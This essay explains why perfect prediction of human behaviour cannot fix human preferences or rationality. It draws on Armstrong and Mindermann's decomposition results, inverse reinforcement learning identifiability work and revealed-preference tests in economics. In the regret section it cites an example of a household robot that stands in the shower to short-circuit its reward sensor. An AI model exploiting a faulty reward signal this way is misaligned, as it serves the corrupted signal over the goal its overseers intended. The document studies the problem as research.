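# Could a superintelligent AI that predicts humans perfectly still conclude that they are rational?

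## The claim and the terms it uses

A person's behaviour depends on what she wants and how well she pursues it. An observer sees only the behaviour and has to infer both the wants and the skill. Economists face this problem when they infer a shopper's tastes from her purchases, as do psychologists when they judge a purchase to be a mistake. AI researchers took it up because they hope to build machines that act on people's behalf, which requires some account of what those people want.

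Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher who worked at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, thinks that no amount of observation alone can solve the problem. In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* (2019), he imagined a superintelligent AI, roughly one that far exceeds people at every intellectual task. It has all the world's video feeds, all of Wikipedia and all of social science, and it can predict and manipulate human behaviour perfectly. He wrote that such an AI could "still conclude that humans are fully rational" and that it "would not be wrong".

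Armstrong introduces these lines as a quotation from himself, so the wording must be older than the post, which dates from 6 August 2019. He does not say where he first published them. He wrote the post to answer a reader called Veedrac, who had commented under *Practical consequences of impossibility of value learning* to object to the reasoning behind the claim. That reasoning goes back at least to 2017, when Armstrong and Mindermann gave it a mathematical form in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*.

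Armstrong takes it as common knowledge that people are not always rational. His claim concerns what an AI could conclude from observation, and it has two parts that need different support. The first is that nothing the AI observes would rule out the conclusion that people are rational. The second is that an AI that drew this conclusion would not be making an error. Someone could accept the first part and still think that the AI was wrong about people.

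### What the AI knows

Video feeds and a library of social science record only what people did in situations that arose. An AI that predicts people perfectly also knows what each person would do in situations that never arise. A person's policy is the complete rule that gives her action in every situation, actual or possible.

Suppose that every evening Anna sets her alarm for six the next morning, saying she intends to go running, and every morning she presses the snooze button until half past seven. Her policy includes the snoozing and what she would do in other circumstances. She would get up if the clock were on the far side of the room, if a friend were waiting at the door, or if someone paid her fifty pounds. The policy also covers what she would do under threat, after a sleeping pill, and after a month of skilful persuasion that running ruins the knees. Since speech is behaviour, it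 includes what she would answer at noon if someone asked whether she had really wanted to get up.

Drugs and threats belong on the list because people are physical things. Armstrong points out in *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* that even a fully rational human would be open to "coercive brain surgery" and many milder manipulations. His toy example is an agent that presses one button until an outsider operates a switch, then presses a different button until the outsider operates the switch again. Anyone who knows the agent's policy knows both habits and what makes it change from one to the other. The power to manipulate people perfectly therefore adds control over the inputs, but no knowledge beyond what perfect prediction already provides.

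In the same post, Armstrong also lets the observer learn the policy by inspecting the person's brain wiring. He argues that once the observer knows the policy, it can learn nothing more by watching the person. Armstrong and Mindermann build this into their model by assuming that the AI knows both the policy and the environment perfectly. They do so to separate the question of how an AI learns about people from the question of what it could infer once it had learned everything. No real system knows this much, but the assumption is deliberately generous. The most natural reply to the claim is that an AI in doubt about people should collect more data, and the assumption rules this out because the AI already knows what the data would show.

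### Predicting, explaining and evaluating

The AI can predict that Anna will press the snooze button at 6:00, 6:10 and 6:20. Explaining her behavior means saying why she does this, and there are several ways to do so. One is to describe the nerve cells involved. Another is to adopt what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance, which means treating her as a rational agent, working out what she ought to believe and want given her place in the world, and expecting her to act accordingly. Dennett regarded this as a method of prediction, and often a good one. For example, a person can use it to guess a chess program's next move without knowing its code.

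Evaluating the snoozing means judging whether Anna did well or badly by her own wants. She may have slept through something she cared about, or she may have got what she wanted and her talk of running may be for show. The AI's forecast is the same in both cases, including what she will say about it at noon.

*Practical consequences of impossibility of value learning* gives the example of a company that wants less clickbait on its feed. Clickbait is, roughly, whatever people are likely to click on but would not really want to see. The company can measure clicks. To judge whether readers wanted to see something, which is a question about their preferences, the programmers who label the examples use their own sense of what people want. In the discussion under *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Armstrong similarly says that the superintelligent AI could predict people without human empathy,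 but would need something like empathy to divide human behaviour into wants and mistakes the way humans do.

### Policy, planner and reward function

Armstrong and Mindermann state the problem in the notation of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns to act so as to collect reward. The person's world is a set of states. In each state she can take one of a finite number of actions, and known probabilities determine which state comes next. A policy, written π, assigns an action to every state. A reward function, written R, is a numerical statement of what the person wants: it gives every action in every state a value between −1 and 1. Between the two stands the planner, written p, which takes a reward function and returns a policy:

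p(R) = π

A decomposition of the observed policy is a planner and a reward function that together produce that policy. Such a pair is compatible with the policy, meaning that it reproduces the person's behaviour exactly in every state.

Anna's decision at six o'clock is a small example. Let R₁ give getting up the value 1 and snoozing the value 0, and let R₂ reverse the two numbers. Let p₁ be a planner that picks snoozing when the bed is warm, even if this yields less reward, and let p₂ be one that always picks the action with the highest value. Then p₁(R₁) and p₂(R₂) are both snoozing, so both pairs are compatible with what Anna does at six. Under the first pair, she wants to run but gives in to the warm bed, while under the second she wants to sleep and acts rationally on that.

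A planner is a function on all reward functions, so it determines not only what a person does given her actual wants but also what she would do if she wanted something else. For example, if p₂ is given R₁, Anna gets up. Anna's policy doesn't include this case, because it lists what she does in each situation, including hypothetical ones, but not what she would do there with different wants.

The planner includes everything between what a person wants and what they do, such as skill, bias, forgetfulness, weakness of will and beliefs. In p(R) = π, knowledge can only go in the planner. This is easy to miss because everyday talk treats beliefs and desires as two separate things in the head, and Armstrong himself, in a talk on the same result, drew an agent with separate boxes for knowledge and preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann list false beliefs alongside forgetfulness and limited planning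 as effects of people's limited cognitive capacity.

Suppose Anna drives to a shop for milk and finds that it closed down last week. Her reward function assigns value to milk, and her mistake about the shop is part of her planner. Whether the trip counts against her rationality depends on what "situation" means. If it means the world as it actually is, the trip does count against her, because driving to a closed shop was not the best action available. Armstrong and Mindermann note that their setting can also represent an agent who sees only part of the world. In that case, an honest mistake need not count against her, but ignoring the notice on the shop door still would.

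Regret puts a number on falling short. It is the value lost, by a given reward function, compared with the best possible policy:

Reg(π, R) = V(π\*, R) − V(π, R)

Here V(π, R) is the total reward under R that a person can expect from following π from some starting state, and π\* is the policy that maximizes this expected total. If ten mornings count equally and nothing else matters, the same behavior gives Anna a regret of 10 under R₁ and zero under R₂. Regret can also be measured for an AI. If an AI disconnects Anna's alarm because it takes R₂ to be her reward function, but R₁ was the right one, its regret is 10.

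### Three meanings of "rational"

In Armstrong's claim, a fully rational person is one who chooses the best available action, by her own reward function, in every situation. He says in the talk that on this theory "every single decision we make is the absolute optimal decision". A single lapse anywhere in the policy is enough to fail this standard, but how hard it is to meet depends entirely on which reward function is hers. *Humans are stunningly rational and stunningly irrational* makes the related point that whether people are rational is an ill-posed question until one says what they are being compared with. That post fixes a reward function beforehand, a mixture of things such as wealth, security, status, happiness and friendship, and by that measure people fall far short of a perfect maximiser. The AI in Armstrong's claim starts without any such list, so it has to settle on p and R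 together.

"Rational" can also mean consistent from one choice to the next. A reader's comment under *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* describes someone who trades tokens A and E for a B, the B for a C, and the C for an A. She is back where she started, minus one E. Then she trades her A for ten Es, so she evidently does care about Es. The commenter adds that calling her inconsistent assumes that tokens have value only in themselves and that she gets nothing out of trading. Armstrong and Mindermann's reward functions don't require this. They can assign value to actions in states, and a state may include the whole history before it, so each trade could be the best one by her own reward function when she makes it. Consistency also doesn't guarantee full rationality, since a person who always picked what she liked least would be as consistent as one who always picked what she liked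 best.

People also use "rational" to mean wanting sensible things. A man who spends his savings on building a full-size cathedral out of matchsticks may do it very efficiently, but his neighbours will still call him irrational because they object to his reward function. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a version of Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, the idea that an artificial agent's final goals and its level of intelligence are independent. Whether or not the thesis is right about machines, it relies on the same distinction between skill at pursuing a goal and the good sense of having it.

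If a superintelligent AI concluded that people are fully rational, it would mean only that they choose what is best by their own reward functions. The AI would not have shown that their choices pass an economist's test of consistency, or that what they want is wise.

### Why an AI would need to know what people want

Alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want them to pursue. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) criticises the idea that AI should serve human preferences, which it says "dominates both the theory and practice of AI alignment", and lists the difficulty of inferring preferences from behaviour among the approach's known problems. In *The dangers in algorithms learning humans’ values and irrationalities*, Gorman and Armstrong (2022) warn that a system trained on human behaviour may mistake people's irrationalities for their values and then optimise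 for those irrationalities.

Asking people what they want does not fully solve the problem because, as Gorman and Armstrong observe, people often do not say what they really want. Economists instead infer what they call revealed preferences from people's choices, assuming that people choose rationally. But irrelevant changes in how someone presents a choice can alter what people choose, which casts doubt on that assumption.

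Inverse reinforcement learning is the machine-learning version of the same idea. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for a good policy given a reward function, while the inverse method uses observed behaviour to infer the reward function behind it. A machine that only imitated a person would copy her errors too. Armstrong and Mindermann explain that researchers often prefer to learn the reward function when the machine has to outperform people or work in surroundings where nobody has shown it what to do. A reward function is also usually much shorter to state than a policy.

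An algorithm that infers reward from behaviour has to assume something about the planner, usually that people are rational or nearly so. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, Andrew Ng, Stuart Russell and Pieter Abbeel wrote the first papers in the early 2000s and looked for the reward function under which the observed policy beat its rivals by the widest margin. Later work allowed for some suboptimal behaviour. The approach that mostly replaced these methods assumes Boltzmann rationality, which means that people make random errors but choose better options more often. The probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of its value.

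Random error describes Anna poorly. With the values in R₁, and the noise set so that the formula applies as it stands, she would snooze on about 27 per cent of mornings, and her chance of snoozing ten mornings in a row would be around two in a million. An algorithm that assumes random error will therefore infer that she prefers her bed. That may be true, but it would infer the same about a woman who longs to run and fails every time, because the model allows for occasional slips but not for a consistent weakness. Owain Evans and colleagues showed in 2015 that repeated mistakes of this sort distort the inference. Their own method infers preferences together with particular biases, such as short-sighted planning, but a programmer has to choose beforehand which biases to look for.

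Armstrong and Mindermann knew of no general method for inferring the reward function of an agent whose degree of rationality is unknown. They asked what an AI could infer about the planner p and the reward function R if it knew the policy π completely and assumed nothing about p. They concluded that the policy alone does not determine a unique pair (p, R).

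## Why perfect prediction leaves rationality undetermined

### Any reward function fits any policy

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy*, which is the Occam's razor paper under an earlier title, count any function from reward functions to policies as a planner, however strange. With that much freedom, their Theorem 1 follows almost at once:

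For every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π.

To prove it, let p be the planner that returns π for every reward function. Then p(R) = π for the R in question.

The theorem does not depend on this constant planner, which looks like a cheat because nobody plans that way. Compatibility requires only that a planner return π when given R, so it can return any policy for other reward functions. For example, it could return the best possible policy for each of them. This planner describes a woman who would competently pursue any goal except the one she has. Her behaviour cannot refute this description, because she never acts on the other goals.

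By Theorem 1, a person's policy rules out no reward function, so it leaves open what the person wants. Armstrong's claim is about rationality, so it needs a result about planners, and a policy does rule out some planners. Armstrong and Mindermann note that a planner remains possible only if it can produce the observed policy from some reward function. For example, a planner that outputs "sleep" in every situation is ruled out once the person stays up. The claim therefore depends on whether a rational planner can produce every policy, including those of people who seem to manage their lives badly. It can, and for each one it is easy to write down a reward function that makes it do so.

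### Three decompositions built from the policy

Given a person's policy π, we can define a reward function R_π that assigns 1 to π(s), the action the person takes in state s, and 0 to every other action in that state. Under R_π, the person wants, in every situation, to do exactly what she does. The greedy planner p_g picks the action with the highest immediate reward in each state. In state s that action is π(s), so p_g(R_π) = π.

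Greedy planning is optimal under R_π, though it is usually a poor way to pursue a goal. A chess player who captured every piece on offer would soon lose, because an action with a high immediate reward can lead to a worse position. Under R_π, a person who follows π receives the maximum reward of 1 at every step, so no other policy has a higher total. A planner that looked a hundred moves ahead would choose the same actions. The person's regret is zero from every starting state, so she is fully rational in the sense that Armstrong's claim requires.

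The anti-rational decomposition comes from changing two signs. Write −R for the reward function that negates every value in R, and −p for the planner that does with R what p would have done with −R. The two changes cancel:

(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π

Applied to the fully rational pair, this gives a person who attaches −1 to whatever she does and 0 to everything else, and whose planner always picks the action with the lowest value. She hates each thing she does and does it every time. As long as she always has an alternative, her regret is 1 per step. (A footnote in the paper has −1, which must be a slip of sign, since regret cannot be negative.)

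The sign change works on every compatible pair, including the sensible ones. Suppose a psychologist has an excellent account of what a patient wants and where his judgement fails him. Reversing both signs in that account produces another that predicts the same behaviour in every situation.

In the indifferent decomposition, the reward function is zero everywhere and the planner is the constant one from the proof of Theorem 1. The person wants nothing and follows π regardless of the reward. Her regret is zero because every action earns the same reward. Under the definitions, she is both fully rational and anti-rational, because no available action was better or worse than the one she took.

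### A phone at bedtime

Suppose Ben goes to bed at eleven every night. If his phone is within reach, he scrolls until two, and if it is in another room, he sleeps. Both situations are equally common, and what he does one night has no effect on where the phone is the next. He could always leave the phone alone when it is beside him, or fetch it when it is in another room. The table lists five decompositions of his policy. In the middle columns, the first number is the value of scrolling and the second is the value of sleeping.

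| What Ben wants | Phone in reach (scroll, sleep) | Phone in another room (scroll, sleep) | What the planner does | Average regret per night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly what he does | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | Picks the highest value | 0 |
| Anything but what he does | −1, 0 | 0, −1 | Picks the lowest value | 1 |
| Nothing | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | Scrolls if the phone is in reach and sleeps if not, whatever he wants | 0 |
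| Sleep | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | Scrolls if the phone is in reach; otherwise picks the highest value | 0.5 |
| To avoid sleep | 0, −1 | 0, −1 | Scrolls if the phone is in reach; otherwise picks the lowest value | 0.5 |

Most people who know Ben would choose the fourth row, in which he wants to sleep every night but stays up when the phone is beside him. Sleep is worth 1 to him, so he loses 1 on those nights and nothing on the others, an average loss of 0.5. The fifth row is the negative of the fourth and has the same average loss, but he fails on the other nights instead. In this row he wants to stay up, and he does when the phone is in reach. On the other nights he goes to sleep, although he dislikes it and could have fetched the phone.

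All five rows fit what Ben does, and watching him for longer will not rule any of them out. Talking to him will not either, because what he says is also part of his policy. If he tells a friend at breakfast that he never meant to stay up so late, he is telling the truth according to the fourth row, while according to the first he attaches the value 1 to saying so. Many readers will feel that "wants" no longer means anything in the first row. That is a reasonable complaint, but it does not affect the row's predictions.

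Giving the rows probabilities does not settle which one is right either. Each row predicts Ben's behaviour with certainty, so each new night multiplies all five probabilities by the same factor. If one observer starts out thinking the fourth row ten times as likely as the second, and another thinks the reverse, they will still disagree by just as much after a thousand nights.

Programs that infer preferences do better than this in practice because their designers allow fewer planners. In the 2015 work by Owain Evans and colleagues, a program had to work out the tastes of simulated agents that walked around a grid of vegetarian cafés, noodle shops and doughnut stores. It could choose among six planners, in which the agent was noisily rational, prone to temptation without knowing it, or prone to temptation and aware of it, and either knew or did not know which restaurants were open. Armstrong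 and Mindermann find the program's success unsurprising because none of the six planners was anti-rational.

Even with six planners, the program sometimes inferred only that an agent either made very many random errors or was prone to temptation without knowing it. The amount of noise is hard to infer because an agent that cares which restaurant it reaches but chooses very noisily behaves much like one that hardly cares. The observations narrowed down the pair (p, R), but not R separately.

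### Half of the worst possible regret

An AI that cannot tell which row is right may still have to do something for Ben. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, had already proved a bound on how badly an agent can do in a related problem, where a robot learns its goal from a reward signal that may be faulty. In their example, standing in the shower short-circuits a household robot's sensor, which then reports the maximum reward. The robot does badly by staying in the shower if the shower readings are false, and by baking cakes instead if the cake readings are false and the shower really was good. When any kind of fault is possible, the readings do not help it choose.

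Armstrong and Mindermann put the person's policy in place of the sensor readings and the planner in place of the fault. Let Reg(π) stand for the worst regret that an AI could incur by following policy π, taken over all reward functions the person might have. Then for every policy π,

Reg(π) ≥ ½ max Reg(π′)

where the maximum runs over all policies π′. Whatever the AI does, some reward function makes its regret at least half of the largest regret that any policy could incur.

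The proof compares a reward function R with its negative. Negating R turns the best policy into the worst and changes the sign of every total. If V(π, R) is the total that π earns under R, and best(R) and worst(R) are the highest and lowest totals that any policy could earn, then

Reg(π, R) = best(R) − V(π, R)

Reg(π, −R) = V(π, R) − worst(R)

Adding the two lines cancels V(π, R) and leaves best(R) − worst(R), which does not depend on π. At least one of the two regrets must therefore be at least half of this sum. For the R that makes best(R) − worst(R) largest, the sum equals the largest regret possible for any policy, so the AI's regret is at least half of that maximum under at least one of R and −R. By Theorem 1, both are compatible with everything the person does, so knowing her policy does not rule out regret this large.

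For example, suppose an AI could decide each night whether Ben scrolls or sleeps, and each action has a value between −1 and 1. The most the AI can lose in a night is 2, when it picks an action worth −1 and the other was worth 1. If it always sends him to sleep, it loses 2 every night if he values scrolling at 1 and sleep at −1. Any other fixed rule has the same weakness, because some reward function gives −1 to each action the rule picks and 1 to the alternative. This includes leaving Ben to do as he does now, so the result is no argument for leaving people alone. If the AI instead tossed a coin each night, its expected loss would never exceed 1, half the maximum. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) has a similar case with two states, where the best an agent can do is alternate between them and lose half the attainable value, whichever state was the good one.

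The bound concerns the worst case and ignores how likely that case is, so it does not imply that an AI should toss a coin over Ben's sleep. Suppose the AI is 99 per cent sure that Ben values sleep at 1 and scrolling at −1, and gives the remaining 1 per cent to the reverse. Sending him to bed then has an expected regret of 0.02 a night, while tossing the coin has an expected regret of 1. The result does show that the AI could not have become 99 per cent sure from Ben's policy alone. The argument also depends on −R being possible whenever R is. An AI with some other reason to rule out that Ben wants to avoid sleep could keep its worst-case regret well below half the maximum.

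Everitt and colleagues call their theorem "not surprising", because allowing every kind of fault removes any connection between the true reward and the observed one. Armstrong and Mindermann say much the same about theirs. A referee for their 2018 NeurIPS paper thought the bound added little to the earlier one, and advised them to emphasize their separate argument that preferring simple explanations does not help. The referee was probably right about novelty, but the bound does show that an ambiguity that might have been harmless can leave the person much worse off.

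### What more environments can settle

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning had known from the start that behaviour leaves rewards ambiguous, though they had milder ambiguities in mind. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, the field's founding paper (Ng and Russell, 2000), assumes that the observed agent behaves optimally and describes all the reward functions for which its policy is optimal. Under any such function, the action the agent takes in each state must lead to at least as much total reward as any alternative. A constant reward function always meets this condition, because every action then leads to the same total reward.

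Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, divide the remaining ambiguity about a reward function into two kinds, one of which they call representational. Adding the same amount to every reward, or multiplying all rewards by a positive number, does not change which choices are optimal in any environment, and they regard such differences as no more important than the choice between dollars and cents. They also include the constant reward function in this category, because no series of experiments can rule it out.

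Their other kind, experimental unidentifiability, comes from observing the agent in too few environments. Suppose an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to square x. It may value only x, or it may also value square y and pass through it whenever doing so adds no steps. An experimenter can find out which by moving the walls. If the agent settles for y once x is eleven or more steps away and y is four or fewer, the experimenter also learns roughly how much it values y relative to x.

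If Amin and Singh can design any environment they like, they can recover the reward function to any precision ε, up to the choice of units, in a number of experiments that grows only with the logarithm of d/ε, where d is the number of states. They first have the agent choose between pairs of states, many pairs at a time, until they find the best and worst states. Then, for every other state, they offer a choice between staying there and a gamble between the best and worst states, and adjust the odds until the agent is indifferent. Economists use lotteries in the same way to measure utilities. In a more realistic test on simulated ten-by-ten mazes with rewards of up to 10, even the best method that used a single maze had a largest error of more than 5.

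Agents that make random errors give away more than perfect ones, because the frequency of an error shows how much the agent loses by it. This still does not fix the reward function in a single environment. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sets out a formula for every reward function that fits a given noisy policy:

r(s, a) = log π(a|s) + ν(s) − γ E[ν(s′)]

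Here π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s, γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less, and E[ν(s′)] is the expected value of ν in the next state. The function ν assigns a value to being in each state, and the observer may choose it freely (the paper also lets r and ν vary over time). Each choice of ν gives a different reward function but the same behaviour. It is as if someone paid the agent a sum in each state and took back its expected equivalent at the next step, which would change the agent's income but not its reasons for choosing one action over another. Specialists call this potential shaping, and *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) shows that no amount of data from one environment removes the ambiguity it creates. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result from finite lists of states to much more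 general spaces.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch showed in 2021 that an observer can also resolve the ambiguity for noisy agents of this type by watching them pursue the same reward function under two different discount factors, or in environments that differ enough. Researchers have since studied which environments to use. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) describes two mazes with the same kinds of square but different layouts. A reward function learned from feedback in one maze works in both, but feedback from the other leaves an ambiguity, so a reward function learned there can fail in the first. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives algorithms for choosing environments to learn a transferable reward function from few demonstrations. This suits a robotics laboratory, where changing the weight of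 an object is easy but every demonstration needs a skilled operator.

The ambiguity is often harmless until someone uses the inferred reward in a new environment. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) explains that the ambiguity could be ignored in much of the earlier work because all the reward functions that fitted the data led to the same results on the task at hand.

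These results all hold the planner fixed. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) start from a planner chosen in advance, which they call a behavioural model, and work out which reward functions it maps to the same policy. They do this for optimal agents and two kinds of noisy agent. They list Armstrong and Mindermann's problem separately, because there an algorithm has to learn both the reward function and the behavioural model from one stream of data. They also doubt that anyone will ever write down a fully accurate behavioural model of people.

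Choosing a more human planner does not necessarily make the reward easier to find. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) considers agents whose preferences shift as a reward draws nearer, as people's often do. In its example, joining a gym has the value −1, exercising −16 and enjoying the results 30, and the agent divides a reward t steps away by 1 + t. Before joining, the agent values the whole plan at −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, so joining looks better than going home, which is worth 0. Once the agent has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, and going home looks better. An agent that does not foresee this change will join and never exercise, while one that foresees it will not join. An observer who sees someone decline to join therefore cannot tell whether that person expects not to follow through or has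 no interest in exercise.

Knowing the man's planner would remove that uncertainty, but Skalse and Abate prove that another would remain. Suppose the observer knows exactly how he discounts the future and has unlimited data on his behaviour in one environment. Outside some special cases, a second reward function would produce the same behaviour but have a different best policy for someone who discounts consistently over time. An adviser therefore could not work out from his behaviour there what he would do without his weakness.

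Unlike all these observers, Armstrong's AI has the agent's policy for every situation, including every maze an experimenter could build. It can therefore predict the results of Amin and Singh's experiments before anyone runs them. But it lacks the assumption that the agent was choosing what was best for itself, which Amin and Singh used to infer a reward function from those results.

Economists and computer scientists make this choice differently while using the same formula. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes how both fields arrived at the formula behind Boltzmann rationality. If the formula describes random errors, Anna wants to run but snoozes by mistake on about 27 per cent of mornings. In the economists' models, she also responds to passing influences on her preferences that the observer cannot see. She still snoozes on about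 27 per cent of mornings, but only when staying in bed is worth more to her, so she never makes a mistake. Her average regret is about 0.27 a morning on the first account and zero on the second.

Either account may work well enough for forecasting. Rawat and Rust report that Google Maps improved the quality of its recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent after inferring travellers' preferences from 110 million trips. Drivers who know their way around probably choose their routes fairly well, so assuming they are nearly rational does little harm, though the same assumption is less safe for Ben at bedtime.

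Amin and Singh's procedure assumes that the agent is rational, and if that assumption is badly wrong, the procedure can get the agent's preferences backwards. In their setting, rewards belong to states and stay the same when the maze walls move. This rules out many reward functions on which the agent simply wants to do whatever it does, but it does not rule out the negative of the agent's true reward function. Suppose an agent always did the worst thing available by its own reward function. In every maze, its behaviour would be optimal for the negative of that function. The experimental results would all be consistent, and Amin and Singh would recover the agent's reward function to any precision they liked, but with its best and worst states swapped.

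## When calling behaviour rational says anything

Anna is fully rational whether she snoozes or gets up, because for each choice there is some reward function that gives it the highest value. An obvious objection is that "humans are fully rational" is then an empty claim, since no behaviour could refute it. The AI could have said the same of any creature before watching it do anything.

The objection is right that the verdict has no content, but the verdict is still true of Anna's policy because it is true of every possible policy. To say something about people in particular, the AI would have to exclude some reward functions beforehand, as economists do whenever they test whether consumers are rational.

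### A test that shoppers can fail

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed studying a consumer's preferences from her purchases alone. If she buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, she reveals that she prefers the first. Under the weak axiom of revealed preference, she should not then buy the second basket, at other prices, when she could have afforded the first. *A Rationalization of the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference* (Aguiar, Hjertstrand and Serrano, 2022) describes a version of this axiom as "minimal and appealing".

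The weak axiom compares two baskets at a time, so it can miss a longer cycle in which a shopper prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. The generalized axiom (GARP) covers cycles of any length. It forbids any chain of purchases in which she chose each basket when she could have afforded the next, and chose the last basket when the first was strictly cheaper.

A utility function gives every basket of goods a number, much as a reward function does for actions. Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite list of purchases fits some utility function that always gives more goods a higher number if and only if the list satisfies GARP, meaning that it contains no forbidden cycle. If rationality means maximizing such a function, GARP is all that it requires of a shopper.

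One half of the theorem is easy. Around a forbidden cycle, utility could never rise from one basket to the next and would have to fall at least once, so the first basket would be worth more than itself. For the other half, Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, give a proof that builds the utility function. It looks for a utility level u and a positive number λ for each purchase, such that for every pair of purchases s and t

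u_s ≤ u_t + λ_t (cost of basket s − cost of basket t, both at the prices of purchase t)

Here λ_t is roughly what one more unit of money would have been worth to the shopper at purchase t. If there is no forbidden cycle, such numbers exist, and a computer can find them quickly. The utility of any basket x is then the smallest value, over all purchases t, of u_t + λ_t (cost of x − cost of basket t).

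Suppose Carla buys fruit twice. On Monday apples cost 1 and pears cost 2, and she buys one apple and two pears for 5. On Tuesday the prices are swapped, and she buys two apples and one pear, again for 5. At Monday's prices, Tuesday's basket would have cost only 4, leaving her enough for a third apple. If she always prefers more fruit to less and chose the best basket she could afford, she must strictly prefer Monday's basket to Tuesday's. But on Tuesday she could have bought Monday's basket for 4, so by the same reasoning she must also strictly prefer Tuesday's basket to Monday's.

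In Afriat's inequalities, writing M for Monday and T for Tuesday, her purchases require

u_T ≤ u_M − λ_M and u_M ≤ u_T − λ_T

Adding the two inequalities gives λ_M + λ_T ≤ 0, which is impossible when both numbers are positive. If she had spent her 5 on Tuesday on one apple and three pears, she would have passed. That basket would have cost 7 on Monday, when she was spending 5, so Monday's purchase would not have shown that she preferred Monday's basket to it.

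If λ could be zero, both inequalities would hold with u_M = u_T, and Carla would be indifferent between all baskets. Dziewulski and colleagues point out that such a flat utility function fits every set of purchases, which is why the theorem needs the condition that she always values having more. This condition rules out a person who wants nothing. It also rules out reversing the sign of Carla's utility function, because if her utility rises with every apple, the reversed function falls with every apple. Both exclusions are assumptions about what shoppers want, which Carla's purchases could not establish.

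### How badly a shopper fails

Most people violate GARP if they make enough choices, so economists usually measure how severely they violate it. To compute Afriat's efficiency index, they count a basket as a rejected alternative only if it cost no more than some fraction e of what the shopper spent. Lowering e removes comparisons, and the index is the highest e at which no forbidden cycle remains. Carla's rejected baskets cost 4 when she spent 5, so her forbidden cycle remains until e falls to 0.8, which is her index. A shopper with no forbidden cycle scores 1.

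*Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index* explains the index as a measure of overspending. The 2024 paper defines overspending relative to the utility the shopper was aiming for. If Carla likes Tuesday's basket at least as much as Monday's, then on Monday she paid 5 for a basket no better than one she could have bought for 4. If she likes Monday's basket more, she made the same mistake on Tuesday. She wasted at least a fifth of her money on one of the two days, but her purchases do not show which.

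This assumes that Carla likes the same things on both days. Suppose her utility is apples × pears⁴ on Mondays and apples⁴ × pears on Tuesdays, perhaps because she bakes a different tart each day. Her best choice is then to spend four fifths of her fruit money on pears on Mondays and four fifths on apples on Tuesdays, which is what she did. She still prefers more fruit to less on both days. But if a shopper's utility function may change from day to day and she makes only one purchase a day, she can never contradict herself, because a cycle requires at least two purchases made under the same utility function.

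People often treat such cycles as a failing because a trader could exploit them. A greengrocer with a cold store could buy Tuesday's basket on Monday for 4 and sell it to Carla the next day for 5. He could also buy Monday's basket on Tuesday, keep it until the following Monday and sell it to her at the same profit. If her tastes are constant, he is taking money she need not have spent, but if they change with the day, she is getting the fruit she wants at the going price. In both cases he makes 2 a week and Carla buys the same baskets.

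### How consistent people are

Experiments reduce this problem by having people make many choices in one sitting. In *Who Is (More) Rational?*, Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014) recruited 1,182 adults from a panel designed to represent Dutch-speaking households in the Netherlands. Each person made 25 decisions online, each time dividing a budget between two accounts. The prices of points in the two accounts changed between decisions. At the end, the computer picked one decision at random and paid out one of its two accounts, chosen with equal probability, at 25 cents a point.

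In their 2011 working paper, the efficiency index averaged 0.881. Of the participants, 269 (22.8 per cent) had no forbidden cycles, and 45.2 per cent scored above 0.95, a customary threshold for being close enough to consistent. The researchers also simulated 25,000 subjects who chose points on the line at random, and their average was 0.659. People were therefore far more consistent than the random choosers, though most broke the rule at least once.

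In a later draft, Choi and colleagues (2013) list several ways to break it. A person may miscalculate, click in the wrong place, follow a rule of thumb or respond to how the screen presents the choice. Her preferences may also change between decisions because of something the researchers don't observe, as Carla's did with the day of the week. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, the slips and rules of thumb belong to the planner, and the changing preferences belong to the reward function. The index is the same whichever of these caused the cycle.

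A high score can also come from behaviour that looks foolish. Someone who always puts everything into the left-hand account scores a perfect 1, because she maximizes a utility function that counts only that account. Suppose a point costs 2 on the left and 1 on the right, and she has 2 to spend. She buys an even chance of one point when she could have bought an even chance of two. The second gamble stochastically dominates the first, meaning it gives at least as good a chance of reaching any sum and a better chance of reaching some sums. Choi and colleagues call her preferences "hard to justify" in this setting.

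They therefore applied a stricter test. To each person's 25 decisions they added 25 mirror images with the accounts swapped, as if the person had made those choices too. Only someone who treats the two accounts alike can pass. The average index fell from 0.881 to 0.733, the share above 0.95 fell from 45.2 to 21.2 per cent, and only 24 of the 1,182 people had no violations. The scores fell because the researchers no longer accepted a preference for one account over the other, not because anyone had changed their behaviour.

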